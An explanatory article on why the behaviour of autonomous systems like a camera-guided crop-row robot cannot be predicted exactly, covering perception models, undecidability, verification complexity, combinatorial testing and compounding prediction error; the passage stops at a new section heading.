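# Predicting how autonomous systems behave in all conditions: why exact models are infeasible, and how simulation is used instead

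## What would an exact prediction of an autonomous system have to include?

Autonomous systems are machines that sense their surroundings and steer themselves, such as self-driving cars, drones, field robots and planetary rovers. The people who build, buy or license them want to know in advance how they will behave, since a mistake can injure someone or wreck the machine. Their behavior is harder to predict than that of most machinery because it depends on sensor readings, which change with the weather, the light and whatever is nearby. Much of the software may also consist of neural networks, which engineers train on examples instead of programming line by line.

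An exact prediction would start from a known state and known environmental conditions and give the state at every later moment. The *state* is the few numbers that describe the machine at one moment, such as its position, heading and speed. The *environmental conditions* are everything outside the machine that affects it, including weather, light, road surface and other road users. The prediction would have to work for any conditions in the system's *operational design domain*, the range of conditions its designers intend it for.

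### A vehicle between two crop rows

A small farm vehicle is a simple example because its state has only two variables. *GAS* (Joshi, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) analyses a camera-guided vehicle that drives between two rows of crops to monitor growth and find weeds. The vehicle is based on a real robot described in *Learned Visual Navigation for Under-Canopy Agricultural Robots* (2021). The robot needs a camera because satellite positioning is unreliable under the leaves, where the signal weakens and arrives by several paths. The rows in a typical field are about 400 metres long, and their appearance changes from month to month as the crop grows.

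The two state variables are the heading $\theta$, the angle between the vehicle's direction and the centre line of the gap, and the distance $d$ from that centre line. The model leaves out the vehicle's position along the row. Joshi and colleagues set a limit on each variable, and the states within both limits make up the safe region. The vehicle hits the crop stems if it is more than 0.228 metres from the centre line on either side. If the heading exceeds 30 degrees ($\pi/6$ radians), the neural network that interprets the camera image becomes highly inaccurate, and the vehicle may never recover.

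The conditions cover two crops (corn and tobacco), four growth stages and varying light, and the virtual fields use 30 plant models. The *horizon*, the number of future time steps a prediction covers, is 100 steps of 0.1 seconds each.

### One turn of the loop

The vehicle steers by repeating one short cycle. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, who studied the same robot, write each stage of such a cycle as a function:

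1. At step $t$ the vehicle is in state $x_t$ and the conditions are $e$. Together they determine the camera image, $p = s(x_t, e)$.
2. The neural network turns the image into an estimate of heading and distance, $z = h(p)$.
3. The controller, an ordinary piece of software, turns the estimate into a steering command, $u = g(z)$.
4. The vehicle moves, and its new state depends on the old state and the command, $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u)$.

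Putting each stage inside the next gives a single update equation:

$$x_{t+1} = f\big(x_t,\; g(h(s(x_t, e)))\big)$$

The new state changes the next image, which changes the next command, and so on. Engineers call this a *closed loop*. The true state $x_t$ appears twice in the equation, in the motion function $f$ and in the camera function $s$. The vehicle's motion depends on $x_t$, but the controller has no access to it and steers using the network's estimate of the vehicle's position.

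For the crop-row robot, the last two stages are simple enough to write out. Hsieh and colleagues use these motion equations, here reduced to the two variables that matter:

$$d_{t+1} = d_t + v \sin(\theta_t)\,\Delta t, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \omega\,\Delta t$$

The speed $v$ is 1 metre per second, the time step $\Delta t$ is 0.05 seconds (half the step that Joshi and colleagues use), and $\omega$ is the rate of turn that the controller commands. If $\hat\theta$ and $\hat d$ are the network's estimates, and left of the centre line counts as positive, the controller's rule is

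$$\omega = -\frac{\hat\theta + \arctan(K \hat d / v)}{\Delta t}$$

with $K = 0.1$ and a cap of 0.5 radians per second in either direction.

Suppose the vehicle is 0.10 metres left of the centre line and points straight ahead. With a perfect reading, the rule turns it right at 0.2 radians per second, back towards the middle. If the network estimates the heading 2 degrees too far to the right, the rule instead turns the vehicle left at about 0.5 radians per second, towards the nearer row. If that error changes at random from image to image, later corrections will mostly cancel its effect. If it persists, for instance because of a low sun, the vehicle passes the 0.228-metre limit in about seven seconds, according to the equations. An error of 2 degrees is realistic because it is roughly the average heading error of the best network in *Learned Visual Navigation for Under-Canopy Agricultural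 Robots*.

The field robot is more complicated than this simplified model, so the seven seconds apply only to the model. The robot's software plans its steering differently, and it blends the camera estimates with readings from a motion sensor, using a filter that carries information over from earlier steps. Anything the software stores from one step to the next affects what the vehicle does, so an exact prediction would have to include those stored values along with heading and distance.

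The update equation simplifies the conditions too. Hsieh and colleagues keep $e$ constant during a run, and they acknowledge that real conditions may change over time and that engineers may not even know all of them. *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) gives the environment an update equation of its own,

$$e_{t+1} = F_e(e_t, w_t)$$

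where $w_t$ stands for whatever is unpredictable about the surroundings. For a car that keeps its distance from the car ahead, the other driver's braking would enter here. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, go further in another direction: they let light and weather take any permitted value at every step, and they add a small disturbance to the motion itself.

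An exact prediction therefore needs the full starting state, including the software's memory, the true functions $s$, $h$, $g$ and $f$, and every future value of the conditions and disturbances up to the horizon. Engineers can supply the controller's function because they have its code, but the camera function is difficult because it would have to include the appearance of every leaf and shadow in the field.

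### Trajectory, distribution or outcome

Not every question about the vehicle requires all of this. The most demanding task is to predict the exact *trajectory*, the whole sequence of states $x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots$ up to the horizon. For the crop-row vehicle, that means correctly predicting 100 successive pairs of heading and distance.

A less demanding prediction would give only the *distribution* of states at a later time, that is, how likely each heading and each distance is at step 100 when the starting state and the conditions vary from run to run. Joshi and colleagues pose the problem this way, drawing the starting heading and distance from a normal distribution (a bell curve) and picking the conditions at random. The resulting distribution describes how a large number of vehicles would spread out, but not where any particular vehicle would be.

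The third possibility is to predict only a yes-or-no *outcome*, such as whether the car stayed in its lane or the robot finished the row. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) shows how engineers turn such questions into precise requirements. For example, a vehicle must come within 10 feet of its goal at some point in the next 100 seconds, or two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. A single recorded run can show that a system has broken the aircraft rule, but no number of good runs proves that it never will.

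Some outcomes are slightly more detailed than yes or no. In *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) test a simulated car on a track with obstacles. They record 1 for a completed run and a different negative number for each obstacle the car might hit. This lets them distinguish kinds of failure while still ignoring the car's exact path.

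Predicting an outcome requires less precision than predicting a trajectory. Two runs that differ by several centimetres throughout can both count as safe, so a prediction may get every position slightly wrong and still get the outcome right. Similarly, Hsieh and colleagues point out that a vehicle moves smoothly, so an occasional perception error may not affect safety. This applies only to occasional errors, as the steady 2-degree error above shows.

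These questions are easy to confuse. The distribution of positions at step 100 does not show whether the vehicles stayed safe on the way there, since a simulated vehicle could leave the safe region at step 40 and return by step 100, whereas a real one would have hit the corn. Joshi and colleagues avoid this by no longer counting a run as safe once it leaves the region. The number of steps also matters. A hundred steps of 0.1 seconds is ten seconds of driving, or about 10 metres at the speed that Hsieh and colleagues assume. A 400-metre row would take about 4,000 steps, so predicting that a vehicle will stay safe for 100 steps is a much weaker claim than predicting that it will finish the row.

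### Failure probability

When the conditions vary, the same vehicle will succeed in some runs and fail in others, and the natural summary is a probability. Corso and colleagues define the *failure probability* as an expected value:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\text{the run breaks the requirement}\}\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 if it is false. Averaging it over all possible runs gives the share of runs that fail. This average is defined only if we specify how often each kind of run occurs. The assumed distribution of conditions specifies this, and Corso and colleagues note that it can come from expert judgment or from data.

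The choice of distribution can greatly change the failure probability. In an invented example, the crop-row vehicle fails in 0.1% of runs in young corn and 5% of runs in tall, leafy corn. If 90% of runs are in young corn and the rest in tall corn, its overall failure probability is about 0.6%. If the two kinds of field are equally common, the same vehicle's failure probability is about 2.6%.

Such differences between fields are likely. In *AdaCropFollow*, Sivakumar, Magistri and colleagues trained the 2021 robot's type of network only on images of early-season corn and tested it in three late-season cornfields. Its average heading error was between 0.05 and 0.11 radians, or roughly 3 to 6 degrees. Their newer network, after adapting itself to each field with unlabelled images, had errors of about 0.03 radians. The study did not estimate how many crashes these errors would cause, but they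 are errors in the estimate $z$, so they enter the loop at the same point as the 2-degree error.

Any published figure depends on the operating environment in the same way. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives the example of a system that detects people on railway tracks with 99.9999% sensitivity. This means that the system misses at most one person in a million *in the expected operating environment*, and the figure has no clear meaning for a different one. Hsieh and colleagues sampled five kinds of field (three stages of corn and two of tobacco) with equal weight. They caution against reading the resulting percentages as probabilities of safety, because they do not know how often each situation arises in practice. A grower who plants only corn, for example, would need different weights.

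A usable failure probability therefore comes with a requirement, a horizon and a distribution of conditions. The 2026 cruise-control paper is a partial exception, because it fixes the horizon and an acceptable failure probability in advance, then looks for a controller that meets them without assuming that the distribution of the disturbances is known.

### Exact models, simulators and surrogates

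In an exact model, every function in the update equation would be identical to its real counterpart. A *simulator* is software that uses approximations of those functions to compute the surroundings, sensor readings and motion step by step. A *rollout* is one simulated run from a starting state to the horizon. Joshi and colleagues use Gazebo, a widely used robot simulator, to build virtual crop rows and produce a camera image at each step. They feed each image to the vehicle's neural network, as the real camera would.

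An engineer can run a simulator without being able to write a formula for what it will produce. Yaacov and colleagues rely on this. They treat the car's software as a black box, choose an environment, run the simulation and look at what happens.

A *surrogate* is a model that engineers fit to imitate a simulator, a sensor or a whole system, and that takes less computation to run. Akinwande and colleagues replace the camera with a generative model that produces an image from the state and a few physical quantities such as lighting. Hsieh and colleagues replace both the camera and the network with a model that maps the true state directly to a range of possible estimates. Both models are *perception surrogates*. Joshi and colleagues replace the entire loop with a polynomial.

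| Part of the loop | Exact model | Simulator | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, $s$ | The real camera in the real field | Computer-generated image of a virtual field | Fitted model that produces an image, or skips the image and produces an estimate |
| Network, $h$ | The real network | Usually the same network | The same network, or part of the fitted model |
| Controller, $g$ | The real code | Usually the same code | The same code, or part of the fitted model |
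| Motion, $f$ | The real vehicle on real soil | Approximate equations of motion | The same equations, or part of the fitted model |

*Learned Visual Navigation for Under-Canopy Agricultural Robots* called building a simulator infeasible for this task, and gave that as one reason for training the robot's network on images from real fields. Hsieh and colleagues and Joshi and colleagues nevertheless built virtual fields for testing. Virtual leaves and shadows may not resemble real ones closely enough, and engineers call the difference between a simulated result and the real one the *reality gap*. A surrogate adds a further layer of approximation. If engineers fit it to a simulator, they can check it against as many rollouts as they can run, but even a surrogate that matched the simulator perfectly would reproduce whatever the simulator gets wrong about the field.

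## Why can an exact prediction not be computed?

Four obstacles prevent an exact prediction. Nobody can write down an exact model of what a camera will see. Even with such a model, some questions about a machine's behaviour have no general method of solution, and many of the rest would take too long to answer. Finally, nobody has a complete list of the conditions a machine will meet, or knows how often each will occur.

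In practice, the incomplete list of conditions is usually the obstacle that most limits prediction. Engineers can work around the other three by accepting approximate answers, but a faster computer or a better algorithm cannot add a condition to the list if nobody has thought of it.

### No formula for the camera

The crop-row vehicle's motion equations fit on one line, but Akinwande and colleagues note that its camera function, $s(x_t, e)$, has no closed-form description, so no finite formula made of standard functions gives the image. The brightness of a single pixel may depend on the angle of a leaf, the water on it, the position of the sun and the dust on the lens.

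One way to avoid the formula would be to prove that the controller steers safely for *every* possible image, which would cover all weather without describing it. This is difficult because most arrays of pixel values are not possible photographs, as Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) point out in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* for colour images of 256 by 256 pixels. Each such image consists of 196,608 numbers. If each number has 256 levels, the count of different arrays has more than 473,000 digits, and nearly all of these arrays look like static.

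Even a realistic image can mislead a controller if it doesn't match the vehicle's position. If the vehicle is right of the centre line but the controller receives a photograph taken from the left, it will steer the wrong way. No controller can be safe for every image in every state, so a proof of safety has to exclude the images that cannot occur in each state, which requires a description of those that can. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) report in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* that there is no established method for describing the range of real images mathematically.

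Engineers don't need a formula if they can obtain an image for any state they choose. Chakraborty and Bansal used the flight simulator X-Plane to do this for an aircraft that steers along a runway using a camera on its wing. They placed a grid over the aircraft's three state variables (sideways position, distance along the runway and heading), with 101 values per variable and 1,030,301 points in total. Neighbouring points are 22 centimetres apart across the runway. The simulator supplied the image at each point, and the aircraft's network and controller turned it into a steering command. The researchers used these commands to compute which starting states would eventually take the aircraft off the runway.

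The method gives an approximate answer, and each grid applies to one runway at one time of day. It also uses simulated images instead of real ones. Akinwande and colleagues state that, in general, a safety guarantee holds for the real system only to the extent that the model of the sensor and scene is accurate.

### Questions that no algorithm can settle

Even with an exact model of a machine, it may be impossible to compute whether the machine can ever reach an unsafe state. Computer scientists call this the *reachability problem*. For many models of software-controlled machines, it is *undecidable*, which means that no algorithm gives the correct yes-or-no answer in every case after a finite time.

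The usual model of such a machine is a *hybrid automaton*, which has a finite set of modes and a few real-valued variables. Each mode has a rule for how the variables change continuously. When a stated condition holds, the automaton can jump to another mode, and the jump may reset some of the variables. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) gives the example of a water tank whose level falls by 2 to 4 centimetres per second with the valve in one position and rises by 1 to 3 centimetres per second with it in the other. The crop-row vehicle also fits this model. Its controller limits the rate of turn, so it has one mode for turning left at the limit, one for turning right at the limit and one for everything in between.

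In a result first presented in 1995, Henzinger and colleagues proved undecidability by showing that a hybrid automaton can imitate a simple computer called a *two-counter machine*. Mitra's lecture slides, *Reachability analysis*, describe this machine as a short program with two counters that hold whole numbers. The program can add one to a counter, subtract one, or jump to another line if a counter is not zero. Mitra's example multiplies 2 by 3. It sets the first counter to 2, then repeatedly adds 3 to the second and subtracts 1 from the first until the first reaches zero and the second holds 6. Marvin Minsky proved in 1967 that no algorithm can determine, for every such program, whether it will halt.

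The imitation works as follows, with the speeds that Henzinger and colleagues use in one of their illustrations:

1. Each line of the program becomes a mode of the automaton.
2. A clock $c$ stores a counter. The counter value $u$ corresponds to the clock value $2 \times (1/2)^u$, so 0, 1, 2 and 3 become 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25.
3. Adding one to the counter therefore means halving the clock. The automaton works in rounds of 4 time units, and every clock returns to zero when it reaches 4. A clock that nothing else disturbs has the same value at the end of a round as at the start.
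4. To halve the clock, the automaton uses an extra variable $z$ that can run at speed 1 or speed 2. Suppose $c$ is 1. It reaches 4 after 3 time units, and the automaton then sets both $c$ and $z$ to zero. With $z$ running at speed 1, both stand at 1 when the round ends. In the next round, $z$ runs at speed 2 and reaches 8 after 3.5 time units. The automaton resets $c$ at that moment, which leaves it half a unit to run, so it ends the round at 0.5.
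5. Subtracting one doubles the clock, by the same method with the two speeds in the opposite order. To test whether the counter is zero, the automaton checks whether the clock stands at 2.

The automaton reaches the mode for the program's last line if and only if the program halts. An algorithm that solved every reachability problem would also solve Minsky's halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

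Limiting the size of the variables does not help, because no clock in this construction exceeds 4. Henzinger and colleagues point out that the construction stores large counter values by using the density of the real numbers (there are always more numbers between any two). After 50 additions, the clock would hold about $1.8 \times 10^{-15}$, and the automaton would still have to tell this value apart from one half its size.

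The same paper shows that reachability is decidable for a class called *initialized rectangular automata*. In each mode, every variable's rate of change must stay within a fixed interval, as in the water tank. No rule may compare two variables. Whenever a jump changes the interval for a variable's rate, it must also give that variable a new value. For this class, Henzinger and colleagues found an algorithm whose memory use grows only polynomially with the size of the automaton. Dropping either of the last two restrictions makes the problem undecidable again, and so does adding a single stopwatch to an automaton that otherwise has only ordinary clocks.

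Most vehicles fall outside the decidable class. When a car brakes, its speed starts to change at a new rate but does not jump to a new value. In the crop-row vehicle, the distance from the centre line changes at a rate that depends on the heading, so the two variables are not independent.

### Why undecidability is rarely the working limit

The counter construction requires unlimited time and perfect precision, which engineers normally don't need. The crop-row vehicle's horizon is 100 steps, and a computer can always work through one run of that length step by step. Checking infinitely many starting states at once is harder, but Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) proved in *δ-Decidability over the Reals* that such questions become decidable if every variable has stated bounds and the answer may include a small numerical tolerance, $\delta$.

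Their algorithm takes a statement and answers either that it is true or that a slightly stricter version of it is false. For example, the stricter version of "some $x$ in this interval is greater than 0" is "some $x$ in this interval is greater than $\delta$". In borderline cases both answers are correct, and the algorithm may return either. The general problem remains undecidable if either the bounds or the tolerance $\delta$ is missing.

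Gao, Kong and colleagues (2014) apply this idea to hybrid automata in *δ-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems*, with a limit on the running time and on the number of jumps. The answer is now either "safe" or "$\delta$-unsafe", where "$\delta$-unsafe" means that some small change to the numbers in the model would let it reach an unsafe state. For the crop-row vehicle, "safe" would mean that no permitted starting state leads to a collision within the horizon. They argue that engineers should treat a $\delta$-unsafe system as unsafe anyway, because real machines are always subject to slight disturbances.

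The program dReach checked a model that contains the full equations of motion of a quadcopter (a drone with four rotors). With a tolerance of 0.01, the check took 2.4 seconds for one mode change and 13.8 seconds for three. The tolerance applies to each formula in the model, so it does not guarantee that the predicted position is correct to within 0.01.

These times do not apply to every system. The worst-case running time grows exponentially, and dReach could not finish in reasonable time on a system of only three equations that another program handled efficiently. Once an engineer has set bounds and a tolerance, the remaining difficulty is computing time. The method also requires equations for the whole system, so it does not solve the problem of the missing formula for the camera.

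### Too many combinations

Suppose ten factors, such as rain, fog, sun angle and crop height, affect a vehicle, and each has ten levels. Together they have $10^{10}$, or ten billion, combinations. At one second per simulated run, one computer would need about 317 years to try them all, and a thousand computers would need about four months. More computing power helps, but adding factors soon cancels the gain. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives the example of a device with 20 inputs of ten values each, which has $10^{20}$ combinations. At the same speed, the thousand computers would need about three billion years to try them all.

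This count assumes that conditions stay constant during a run. If all ten factors could change at each of 100 steps, there would be $10^{1000}$ possible sequences.

Instead of running every case, we can try to prove a property for a whole range of inputs at once. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) explains why this takes so much computation for neural networks. The networks in the paper contain many small units called ReLUs (rectified linear units), each of which computes $\max(0, x)$. A unit passes a positive number on unchanged and replaces a negative number with zero. If we know which of these two things every unit does, the rest of the calculation is linear and a computer can solve it quickly. However, $n$ units have $2^n$ possible combinations of these behaviors, which is about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 300 units.

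A better algorithm may avoid most of these patterns, but probably not in every case, because the problem is *NP-complete*. This means that it is among the hardest problems whose positive answers are easy to check, and that a fast method for it would give a fast method for all the others. Katz and colleagues argue this by translating a well-known logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to find out whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU can evaluate a clause with inputs $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$:

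$$y = 1 - \max\big(0,\; 1 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3)\big)$$

The result is 1 if at least one of the three inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network then adds the results for all the clauses, and the total can equal the number of clauses only if the puzzle has a solution. Nobody has found an algorithm that solves every such puzzle in time that grows only polynomially with the puzzle's length.

The original proof had a gap, because a network also accepts inputs such as 0.5, which are neither true nor false. Katz and colleagues had added units to rule these out, but Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, showed that the added units accepted every input between 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange instead used units that compute $|x - \tfrac{1}{2}| - \tfrac{1}{2}$, which is zero only when $x$ is 0 or 1. They also proved that the problem is just as hard,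 in this worst-case sense, for networks with a single layer and a single output, but it can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and practical cases are often much easier. Katz and colleagues tested their program on 45 networks of 300 ReLUs each, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. They proved, for instance, that the networks always output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. They also checked whether small changes to an input could alter a network's advice. For one test input, ruling this out took 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01, but about four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

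Those networks take readings of speed and course, which are far simpler than images, and the proofs cover only the network. Katz and colleagues did not prove that an aircraft that follows the advice will avoid a collision, and left that for later work. An exact analysis of a whole run has to include the network once per step, so 100 steps with a 300-unit network would involve 30,000 units. Akinwande and colleagues do analyse several steps together, but this takes so much computation that they do it only for cases that less demanding methods cannot settle.

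The tools are still improving. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts the method to convolutional networks, which are commonly used to process images. Akinwande and colleagues have fully analysed an emergency-braking system after replacing its camera with a model.

### Testing a few factors at a time

Testers of ordinary software can handle the problem of ten billion combinations because most failures depend on only a few factors. Kuhn and colleagues collected evidence of this from several kinds of software. Among 109 medical device recalls with enough detail to analyse, testing all pairs of settings would have revealed 97% of the flaws, and the most complex flaw needed four conditions. In an early web browser and an early web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of failures, and no failure needed more than six. *Our Research Program*, from the US National Institute of Standards and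 Technology (NIST), gives the same maximum of six for thousands of failure reports.

If no failure needs more than two factors, testers only have to try every pair of values. One run tests many pairs at once, as a small example with three factors shows:

| Run | Corn | Sun | Soil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Young | High | Dry |
| 2 | Young | Low | Wet |
| 3 | Tall | High | Wet |
| 4 | Tall | Low | Dry |

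The four runs include every pair of values, such as tall corn with a low sun, at least once, although there are eight possible combinations. Such a table is called a *covering array*.

Ten factors at ten levels form $10 \times 9 / 2 = 45$ pairs of factors, each with 100 pairs of values, so there are 4,500 pairs of values to test. A single run covers 45 of them, so at least 100 runs are necessary. Kuhn and colleagues report that one tool covers all pairs for twenty such factors in 180 runs. The same runs also cover all pairs for any ten of those factors, so 180 runs are enough. At one second each, they take three minutes instead of 317 years.

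NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends testing all combinations of four to six factors for strong assurance, since testing pairs alone is not enough. If each factor has ten levels, covering every combination of four factors takes at least $10^4$ runs. Kuhn and colleagues estimate about 20,000 in practice for 20 factors, which is still manageable. For combinations of six, the minimum rises to a million. Even then, according to NIST, testers are not guaranteed to find every defect.

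The approach transfers only partly to a machine that steers by camera. The table above never combines tall corn, a low sun and wet soil, so tests based on it would miss a failure that occurs only when all three are present. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know in advance how many factors must combine to cause the worst failure. Their survey includes an autonomous system, the planning software on NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft. Testing all pairs found over 80% of some types of bug in the software, but only about half of the bugs in the software's engine and interfaces.

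Continuous quantities cause a different problem, because testers have to divide them into classes and assume that all values in a class have the same effect. That assumption might be reasonable for the amount of fuel in a tank. But glare may blind a camera only within a narrow range of sun angles, and a test at one angle in each class could miss that range.

The order and duration of events matter too. Kuhn and colleagues warn that the method may work less well for real-time software, whose failures can depend on sequences of events. They cite the Mars Pathfinder mission, in which a complex series of events stopped critical parts of the software. Duration also affects the crop-row vehicle, as the steady 2-degree error showed.

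It is also uncertain whether the rule of six applies to neural networks. The evidence comes from conventional programs, where a fault often appears only when a few explicit conditions are met. A network that reads images combines thousands of pixel values, and as Katz and colleagues note, slight changes spread over its input can produce a wrong output. A tester who varies ten named weather factors does not vary those pixel values one by one.

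### Conditions that are not on the list

All of these methods start from a list of conditions that someone has written, but a list for real surroundings can always be extended. Chakraborty and Bansal include buildings, obstacles, the time of day and the camera's settings. On a farm, the list could also include spider webs on the lens, a fallen stalk or a reflective drinks can.

The loss of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 shows how much one missing entry can matter. Its software failed to convert a number, and Kuhn and colleagues explain that the only condition needed to trigger the fault was a higher horizontal velocity than the earlier Ariane 4's. In their terms, this is the simplest kind of failure because it depends on a single factor. One test at the right speed could have exposed the fault, but tests within the Ariane 4's range of speeds would not have, however many were run.

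We can see why computing power does not help by writing the failure probability as a sum. Let $P(c)$ be the share of real operation that takes place under condition $c$, and let $q$ be the share that takes place under conditions missing from the list:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \sum_{c\,\in\,\text{list}} P(c)\,P(\text{fail} \mid c) \;+\; q\,P(\text{fail} \mid \text{unlisted})$$

Simulation can estimate $P(\text{fail} \mid c)$, the failure rate under a listed condition $c$, and more runs make this estimate more precise. The other three quantities are facts about the world that the simulator does not contain.

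Suppose that, with unlimited computing, we could calculate a failure rate of exactly 0.1% over the listed conditions, weighted by how often each occurs. If 1% of real operation falls outside the list, the true failure probability could be anywhere from 0.099% to 1.099%. The upper figure is about 11 times the lower one, and further simulation of the listed conditions would not narrow the range. Not knowing how often each condition occurs creates similar uncertainty even when the list is complete, as the earlier example of young and tall corn showed.

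Engineers do not need to know how often each condition occurs if they can prove that the machine is safe under every condition in a stated set. Akinwande and colleagues aim for this kind of guarantee, but it does not cover conditions outside the set. Making the set extremely broad does not solve the problem, because it would soon include total darkness or a lens covered in mud, and no camera-guided vehicle can drive safely in those conditions. Someone still has to decide which conditions to include. Designers can forbid operation outside the set, but then the machine or its operator has to notice when conditions fall outside it.

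A simulator can still reveal surprises by combining listed factors in ways that nobody anticipated, but it cannot produce a factor that nobody has built into it. New factors have to come from observing real operation, which is slow for the rare ones. If a condition occurs at random once every 10,000 hours on average, there is about a 90% chance that it will not appear in 1,000 hours of recordings.

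## Why do predictions get worse the further ahead they reach?

A rollout computes each state from the one before, so an error at one step becomes part of the input to the next. This happens even if the list of conditions is complete and each step is almost right. Over a long horizon, the prediction's accuracy depends mainly on whether the system's motion shrinks or magnifies small errors.

### How the error adds up

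Suppose that a model starts from the correct state and its prediction for the next step is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$. Suppose also that if we start the model from two slightly different states, the gap between its two predictions is at most $L$ times the gap between the starting states. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) gives the standard definition of $L$, the *Lipschitz constant*, as the largest such ratio over all pairs of states. If $E_h$ is the error after $h$ steps, it grows as follows:

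1. After one step, the error is at most $\varepsilon$.
2. The second step starts from a state that is already wrong by $E_1$. The model multiplies this error by at most $L$ and adds a new error of at most $\varepsilon$, so $E_2 \le L\varepsilon + \varepsilon$.
3. The third step does the same to $E_2$, so $E_3 \le L^2\varepsilon + L\varepsilon + \varepsilon$.
4. After $H$ steps, the sum has $H$ terms, and the formula for a geometric series gives

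$$E_H \le \varepsilon\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}$$

If $L$ is 1, the bound is $H\varepsilon$. *SJEPA* (2026), a paper on models that combine short formulas with neural networks, proves the same bound with an extra term, $L^H E_0$, to account for an error $E_0$ in the starting state.

The table shows the bound for $\varepsilon = 0.01$:

| $L$ | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
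| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.01 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 1.70 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | about 1,400 |

With $L = 0.9$, the error stays below 0.1 however long the rollout. With $L = 1.1$, it could reach about 138,000 times the error of a single step. In that case, making every step ten times more accurate allows only about 24 more steps before the error reaches the same size.

The bound is a worst case, and real errors partly cancel. A vehicle that drives 10 metres cannot end up 1,400 metres off course, so a bound of that size no longer rules out any position the vehicle could reach. In proofs that track every possible state at once, the bounds can become too loose in the same way.

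Some systems have no finite $L$. One example is a car that brakes for an amber light if it is more than 30 metres away and otherwise drives on. Two such cars that start a centimetre apart can end up on opposite sides of the junction.

### Why steering can keep the error small

Near the centre line, the crop-row vehicle's controller sets the heading to about $-Kd/v$. Each step of 0.05 seconds then reduces the distance $d$ by about 0.5%, so $L$ is about 0.995, slightly below 1. If a simulated vehicle and a real one are in slightly different places, both steer towards the same line, and the gap between them shrinks.

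Suppose the simulation assumes perfect camera readings, but the real network has the steady 2-degree heading error from the earlier example. This error pushes the real vehicle about 1.7 millimetres further from the simulated one at every step. The gap stops growing when the 0.5% correction equals the push, at $\varepsilon/(1-L)$, or about 0.35 metres. The gap is therefore bounded, but the bound exceeds the 0.228-metre limit, so it is too large to be useful.

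Unstable motion makes small prediction errors grow. A pole balanced on its end falls faster the further it leans, so two poles that lean very slightly in different directions move apart. A controller can make such a system stable by moving the base under the pole, but only while its motor is strong enough and its readings are good enough. Once the pole leans further than the motor can correct, the errors grow again.

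### Compounding error in learned models

Engineers without accurate equations of motion often train a neural network to predict the next state from the current state and the command. They call the growth of its error over repeated steps *compounding error*. Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) studied its causes in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* by varying one property of a system at a time.

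The simplest test system has three state variables and a number $\rho$ that sets its stability. In the long run, a small disturbance dies out if $\rho$ is below 1 and grows if $\rho$ is above 1. For each setting, networks were trained on 100 runs and tested on another 100. When the system was clearly stable, the error rose briefly and then levelled off. Accuracy fell quickly as $\rho$ approached 1, and above 1 the error grew too fast to plot.

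Other properties mattered less. Random disturbances increased the prediction error but did not make it grow faster. The same was true of increasing the number of state variables from 3 to 81, as long as the researchers kept the system's stability similar. The network's design had some effect, but the best design for one robot was not always the best for another. Lambert and colleagues conclude that the system's dynamics often matter far more than the choice of model or training method.

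A prediction error can level off and still be large. In most of the simulated tasks, the predictions were already useless for control by the time their error leveled off. On the simple test system, predicting zero at every step was about as accurate as using the neural network, so a flat error curve is weak evidence that a network has learned how a system moves.

Low error over a few steps is weak evidence that a model will be accurate over many. *SmallWorlds* (2025) compared several *world models*, networks trained to predict what will be observed after each action. One of them, MoSim, had relatively low error at first, but its error then grew exponentially as it predicted further ahead. Networks that generate video one frame after another can drift in a similar way.

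*SkyJEPA* (Rao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) slowed this growth for a four-rotor drone. It trained a model on 20,000 simulated flights with varying mass, drag and motor behaviour. The model compresses the last half second of states and commands into a short list of numbers and predicts how that list will change. A second network turns the list into corrections to the drone's acceleration, and ordinary equations of motion then give its position and tilt.

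To isolate the effect of compounding, they divided the error of a full rollout by the error of the same model when it receives the true past states at every step. After 60 steps, or three seconds, this ratio was about 1.4 for SkyJEPA and 2.4 for a network that predicts the state directly. The table shows the average errors of complete rollouts:

| Model | Position error | Tilt and heading error |
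|---|---|---|
| Network that predicts the state directly | 8.80 m | 53.4° |
| SkyJEPA without the equations of motion | 5.56 m | 40.2° |
| Rival compressed model with the equations | 1.53 m | 5.28° |
| SkyJEPA with the equations | 1.43 m | 4.71° |

Most of the improvement came from the equations of motion, since the rival model did almost as well once it had them. An error of 1.43 metres is still large for a drone that flies close to a wall.

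### How far ahead the weather can be forecast

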